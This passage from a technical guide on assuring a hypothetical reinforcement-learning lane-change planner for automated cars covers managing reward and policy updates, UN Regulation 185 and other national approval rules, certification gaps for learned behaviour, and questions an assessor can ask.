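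| Change | What to repeat | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| A reward weight | Trace table, hazard analysis of all terms, review, training and every policy test | The guard's code verification and the comparison of the simulator with the road |
| A prompt | Nothing but the log entry if the reward code stays the same; otherwise everything listed for a weight, and a check that the task still fits the generator's rated use | As for a weight |
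| The generator's version | As for a prompt, plus the tool confidence rating and any validation before the team uses the new version | As for a weight |
| The simulator | Comparison with road data, check of the variables the reward reads, and every simulated test; also training, if the policy may have exploited a fault in the old version | Road trials of the same policy |
| A road rule | Context and safety requirements first, then whatever depends on them | Tests of unchanged requirements, if the policy and guard stay the same |

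A new road rule can invalidate the argument without any change to the software. If the speed limit on some motorways falls to 100 km/h, the planner's reward function still rewards speeds up to 108 km/h. The policy file is the same and its old test results are still accurate, but those tests checked the policy against the old limit.

SCSC allows some confidence to carry over from one version of an algorithm to the next, but says this confidence declines as versions accumulate. It suggests always running a minimum set of tests. For a retrained policy, the team should use this fixed set to compare the old and new versions, and use new drives as evidence for release.

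Each update also needs a comparison with the version that first went into service. If five updates in a row each raise the rate of dangerous proposals by 15 per cent, each increase may look minor on its own, but together they double the rate. SCSC warns that an update may improve common situations while making rare ones worse.

If every part of the safety case cites the exact version of every other part, one edit forces changes throughout. SCSC suggests a single index that lists which versions belong together. The planner's index would cover the reward, policy, guard, simulator, test set and argument.

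Installing an update brings further risks. SCSC's objectives include safe behaviour before, during and after the change, for instance by installing the update only when the car is parked and empty. If installation fails, the car can usually return to the last working version. That may not be acceptable if the update was meant to fix a serious flaw, so the car then needs a safe state it can stay in. Some updates also need an authority's approval.

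### Removing the planner's lane-change bonus

Suppose the team changes the weight of the lane-change bonus from 0.2 to 0. The bonus wasn't based on any requirement, so its row disappears from the trace table.

The team then repeats the hazard analysis. On an empty motorway, weaving now earns 60 points, the same as keeping to one lane, so the reward neither favours nor discourages it. The change also removes an incentive for the policy to complete a lane change after the gap has closed. Cutting in for one second now loses the policy 0.5 points instead of 0.3, but braking behind slower traffic still loses it 0.8, so the defeater about cutting in remains. The indifference probability is still 0.15.

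The reviewer ranks the same five sample drives again. The reward now agrees with the reviewer on seven pairs, disagrees on two and ties on one, so the trajectory alignment coefficient is

σ = (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9) = 0.53

compared with 0.4 before. The team trains the new policy from scratch, because a policy that had already learned from the bonus might keep its old habits.

The guard's code has not changed, so its verification is still valid. The staged lane changes need to be reviewed again because the new policy may make different mistakes. The verification team then runs 100,000 new drives. The car no longer weaves, but the policy proposes 20 dangerous lane changes, or one per 5,000 drives, possibly because without the bonus it tried fewer lane changes early in training and had less practice judging gaps.

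If the guard misses one in 1,000 dangerous lane changes, one now gets through every five million drives, twice the permitted rate. The change seemed to improve the reward, but the top claim no longer holds for the new policy, so the team can't release it. The team could train for longer or restore the bonus in its potential-based form, and either choice would produce another policy to test. It could also make the guard stricter, so that it misses at most one in 2,000, but the team would then have to verify the guard again and check how many safe lane changes it blocks.

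## Presenting the case to an approval authority

In many countries, a team with a sound safety argument still needs permission from an approval authority to sell the car. A technical service usually helps the authority by inspecting and testing vehicles. The authority approves a complete automated driving system (ADS) in a vehicle. The hypothetical planner would be one part of that system, and the reward function would appear only in the planner's development records.

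### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two closely related texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They differ mainly in legal force. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 international agreement. An authority in a country that applies the regulation can approve a vehicle type under it, and the other countries that apply it must accept the approval.

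The global regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, and nobody can approve a car under it directly. According to the US road-safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the agreement is expected to begin the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into national law. A party that decides it can't do so sends the UN a written explanation.

Both texts require a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for managing safety. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the system must cover the ADS's whole life cycle and undergo audits. Manufacturers must also record safety-relevant data in the vehicle, monitor and report its performance on the road, and show that their test methods are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation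 on automated driving systems* reports that both texts require a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, which is the same form as the planner's.

The rules contain few fixed thresholds. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) excerpts a March 2026 UN session at which a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley also notes that the rules have no single performance metric.

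The general standard requires the ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the guidance, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this comparison, and it presumes no single approach is better. To defend the planner's target of one crash in ten million drives, the team would need crash figures for careful drivers on similar motorways, based on the same definition of a crash as the target.

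UNECE says the guidance explains the rules without introducing new obligations. The forum may adopt it in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN working documents, a British paper of September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Until the forum resolves these mismatches, a team should agree early with its authority on how the authority will assess each requirement.

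### Whether the UN rules reach the reward function

UNECE identifies the adopted text of Regulation No. 185 as document WP.29/2026/137, with the amendments in WP.29-199-07. The published summaries of the regulation and its guidance list driving performance, interaction with users, safety management, test environments, the safety case and monitoring, but not training objectives or AI development tools. The full text could still contain a relevant sentence, and CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a paper from the suppliers' and carmakers' associations, proposed clarifying a statement on the use of AI in the draft global regulation.

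An authority can examine the reward function indirectly. The safety management system covers development, so an auditor can ask how the manufacturer controls a reward search and who may change a reward weight. The authority can also ask for any evidence that the safety case cites. The planner's argument cites the reward review to show that the policy tests cover the right hazards, so the team should expect to hand over the reward code and its review.

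Presenting the case is harder if a supplier trained the policy. The British government and its approval authority, the VCA, have begun to examine whether a supplier could obtain approval for an ADS as a separate unit and sell it to several carmakers. Their paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the possible problems. A carmaker that buys a trained planner should therefore secure access, in the contract, to the reward function and the records of the search that produced it.

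A UN group on AI has drafted a reference document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that lists reinforcement learning among the main AI approaches. The draft also recognises that developers use AI both to run regulated systems and to create them, as they do with a reward generator. Another draft, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers risks in specification and model training, and notes that current rules may need evaluation for the testing and updating of AI.

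According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has proposed adding organisational risks to the group's catalogue, including a lack of independence between development and verification, and poor change management for AI-related artefacts. A team would run the first risk if it let its generator see the verification tests, and the second if it lost track of which reward trained which policy. The group plans to submit a formal document to the forum in June 2027. Because it will be a reference document, an assessor could take questions from it but could not refuse approval based on it alone.

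### Retraining as a new version

The AI group's draft also covers policies that change after approval. It states that regulated safety systems do not learn through incremental training on the road. Retraining produces a new system version, which needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. The manufacturer then delivers it through a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already recorded the carmakers' association's support for the view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software is itself subject to approval.

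Under this approach, retraining creates a new version even if the reward function stays the same. For example, if the planner's team retrains with the same reward code and a different random seed, the result is a new version, although comparing the source files would show no change. Correcting a comment in the reward code without retraining does not change the approved system. The manufacturer's update procedure therefore has to track the policy file.

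A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would instead add an AI management system to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would check how a company handles data, model development, validation and change control, so they could examine the reward search. The aim is to avoid both AI tests for individual products and re-approval of model updates.

Relying on process alone is risky. The planner's team followed a sensible procedure when it removed the lane-change bonus, but only testing revealed that the new policy was too dangerous to release. A management system could safely replace re-approval only if it required the manufacturer to run such tests and withhold any update that failed them.

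### Monitoring after approval

In-service reports can reveal faults that the approval tests missed, but crashes are too rare to give an early warning. Manufacturers can also track leading indicators, which measure risky situations before a crash. Research that the European Commission presented to the UN in October 2026 tested several on SHRP2, a set of recordings of ordinary drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

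These scores may not carry over to the planner. Training encourages the policy to leave a gap just long enough to avoid the short-gap penalty. The distance to the vehicle ahead could then look acceptable in every report even if the car forced vehicles behind it to brake. The manufacturer should also monitor outcomes that the reward leaves out, starting with braking by the vehicle behind.

### China, the European Union and the United States

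| Market | Instrument | Legal force | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that apply it | UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding type approval | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
| Parties to the 1998 agreement | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | None until a country puts it into national law | Adopted 24 June 2026 |
| China | GB 44721:2026 | Mandatory national standard | New types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
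| European Union | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding type approval | In its consolidated version of 24 March 2026 |
| United States | Guidance from NHTSA | Voluntary | Comments until 31 July 2027 |

China published its standard on 30 July 2026. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) reports that the Chinese representative at the UN described the national rules as based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which can prompt a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't depend on one.

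One of those provisions affects the planner directly. If the person fails to take over, a Level 3 system must make the car safe by itself. It must be able to change lanes to do so, and should aim to stop at the roadside. The planner's reward discourages stopping. A car that drives at 30 m/s for a minute scores 60 points, while one that pulls over after 20 seconds scores about 20. The team would have to program or train the emergency manoeuvre separately, and show that the planner reliably gives up control when the manoeuvre begins.

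The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for fully automated vehicles. Like the UN rules, it covers the manufacturer's safety management system and in-use reporting. According to a recital, it also sets criteria for judging whether the safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios and hazards, and for assessing results from virtual test tools. The planner's simulated tests would need to meet those criteria.

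Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves the safety case before sale. NHTSA represented the country in the UN negotiations and asked for public comment on whether the draft conflicted with US safety standards. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include ones on the safety case, safety management, and verification and validation, but none specifically on training methods. A US team could still use the UN structure for its safety case, which would help if it later sought approval abroad.

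### Where certification breaks down for learned behaviour

Because the rules leave so much of the method to the manufacturer, an assessor may fall back on general principles of software safety. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly set out principles that they consider constant across industries and projects. Engineers know them as the "4+1" principles:

- **Requirements:** the software's safety requirements address its contribution to the system's hazards.
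- **Refinement:** the intent of those requirements survives as engineers break them down.
- **Satisfaction:** the software meets the requirements.
- **Unintended behaviour:** engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software may introduce.
- **Confidence:** confidence in the other four matches the software's contribution to risk.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look for the gaps that prevent AI-based systems from reaching the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They analyse the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments and propose extensions to conventional methods. They claim only that combining these extensions in one framework may help reduce the gaps. The planner has a gap under each of the five principles.

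The planner's requirements are incomplete because nobody has written down everything a competent and careful driver does. In Germany, for example, drivers in stationary motorway traffic have to move aside to leave a corridor for ambulances. Neither the requirements nor the reward covers this, so a reviewer could compare the two and find them consistent. Human drivers already know such rules, but the team has to think of each one or hope that the training traffic includes it.

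Refinement fails at the step from a requirement to a reward weight. Suppose the team requires that no more than one lane change in 10,000 make a following vehicle brake hard, and tries to enforce this with a 5-point penalty each time it happens. Moving from a lane at 24 m/s to one at 30 m/s earns an extra 0.2 points a second, so forcing a way in still increases the total reward whenever more than 25 seconds of the drive remain. How often the policy does this depends on how often the opportunity arises in traffic. No weight by itself expresses a limit of one in 10,000, so a reviewer can't confirm that the penalty preserves the requirement's intent.

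Engineers normally show that software satisfies its requirements partly by measuring how much of the code their tests run. If a branch that handles a sudden cut-in has never run, they know to write another test. In a typical neural network, almost every calculation runs at every step, whatever the traffic. A single uneventful drive could therefore reach nearly full code coverage without showing how the policy handles a cut-in. Coverage does work for the reward function, which has ordinary branches, but full coverage shows only that the tests have run the scoring code.

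Access to the reward function helps most with unintended behaviour, because an engineer can search the function for loopholes such as the one that encourages weaving. Mitigation is less certain, because correcting the reward produces a new policy that may behave differently in any situation, as the planner's did. When engineers fix a fault in conventional code, they can usually work out which other parts the change affects.

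The gap in confidence arises because ISO 26262 has no list of methods for reward functions, so nobody can look up what ASIL D requires of one. Aviation has a similar problem. Its development assurance levels run from E up to A, the most critical. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have applied conventional assurance to machine learning only up to level C, for selected uses such as classifying runway signs. Higher levels need dedicated methods for AI.

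Using a language model to prepare the evidence creates another gap. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) warns that machine-written safety-case fragments can be plausible but false. It calls for expert review and for validation to a level of confidence that matches the target ASIL. If a model wrote both the planner's reward and the justification for the reward's weights, the team would have to validate both uses of the model.

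### Standards in revision

Some of the standards that the safety case relies on will change while the first vehicles go through approval. The ballot on the draft of ISO 26262 Part 8 should close in early January 2027. A team that rated its generator under the 2018 edition should check the rating against the new text once ISO publishes it.

The successor to ISO/PAS 8800 is further away. BSI and ISO presented it to the UN's AI group in June 2026 as "ISO 8800 (2029)", according to GlobalAutoRegs. They propose it as a common framework to connect general AI standards with the needs of the car industry. China's rules take effect for new vehicle types two years earlier, so the first teams to seek approval there will have to do so without it.

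The part of ISO/IEC TS 22440 that contains examples was still a committee draft in spring 2026. UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023, and the UN's AI group lists the standard among its references. A safety case should name the edition of every standard it uses, because an assessor may be working from a later edition.

The UN rules will change too. A new phase of work begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its agenda includes safety cases, system updates and end-to-end AI, in which a single model performs the whole driving task. Japan has raised concerns that such systems make decisions hard to inspect, results hard to reproduce and accidents hard to explain. Good reward records would help investigators reproduce results and explain accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters expect at least two rounds of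 amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### Questions an assessor can fairly ask

No specification defines a correct reward function, so an assessor can't reasonably demand proof that one is correct, but can reasonably ask more specific questions. The table gives the answers for the planner after the team removed the lane-change bonus.

| Question | Answer for the invented planner | Agreed pass mark |
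|---|---|---|
| Which reward, seed and simulator produced this policy? | The version index lists them | Yes: the records match the policy file or they don't |
| Were the reviewers independent? | People from another department reviewed the hazard analysis | Yes: the independence levels in ISO 26262 |
| Why does each term have its weight? | Nobody has justified the collision weight of 50 on safety grounds | None for the weight, but a missing reason is a clear finding |
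| How much crash risk does the reward tolerate? | Up to 15 crashes in 100 drives | None |
| How well does the reward's ranking of drives match a reviewer's? | A coefficient of 0.53 on five drives | None |
| How often does the generator write a faulty term? | Unknown until the team validates it | None: ISO 26262 rates the tool but sets no error rate |
| How closely do simulated drivers match real ones? | The team has compared their braking with motorway recordings | None for this use |
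| Does the car drive as safely as a competent and careful driver? | Not shown: the policy misses the team's own target | A comparison, but no single figure |

Where no pass threshold exists, the team has to propose one and defend it. It should propose the threshold before seeing the results, because a threshold of 0.5 for the ranking coefficient would look suspicious if the team chose it after measuring 0.53. It should also show the thresholds to the authority before training the final policy, while they are still easy to change.

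Authorities may disagree about what evidence is enough. One might accept the planner's ranking coefficient, while another might insist on 0.9 over a hundred drives. Since countries that apply Regulation No. 185 accept each other's approvals, a manufacturer could take its case to the more lenient authority and sell the car in both countries. To encourage consistent decisions, the UN has set up a workshop on implementing the rules, which first met on 15 October 2026 and accepts questions from participants. Carmakers could ask at the workshop, through their association, what evidence authorities expect about a training objective.
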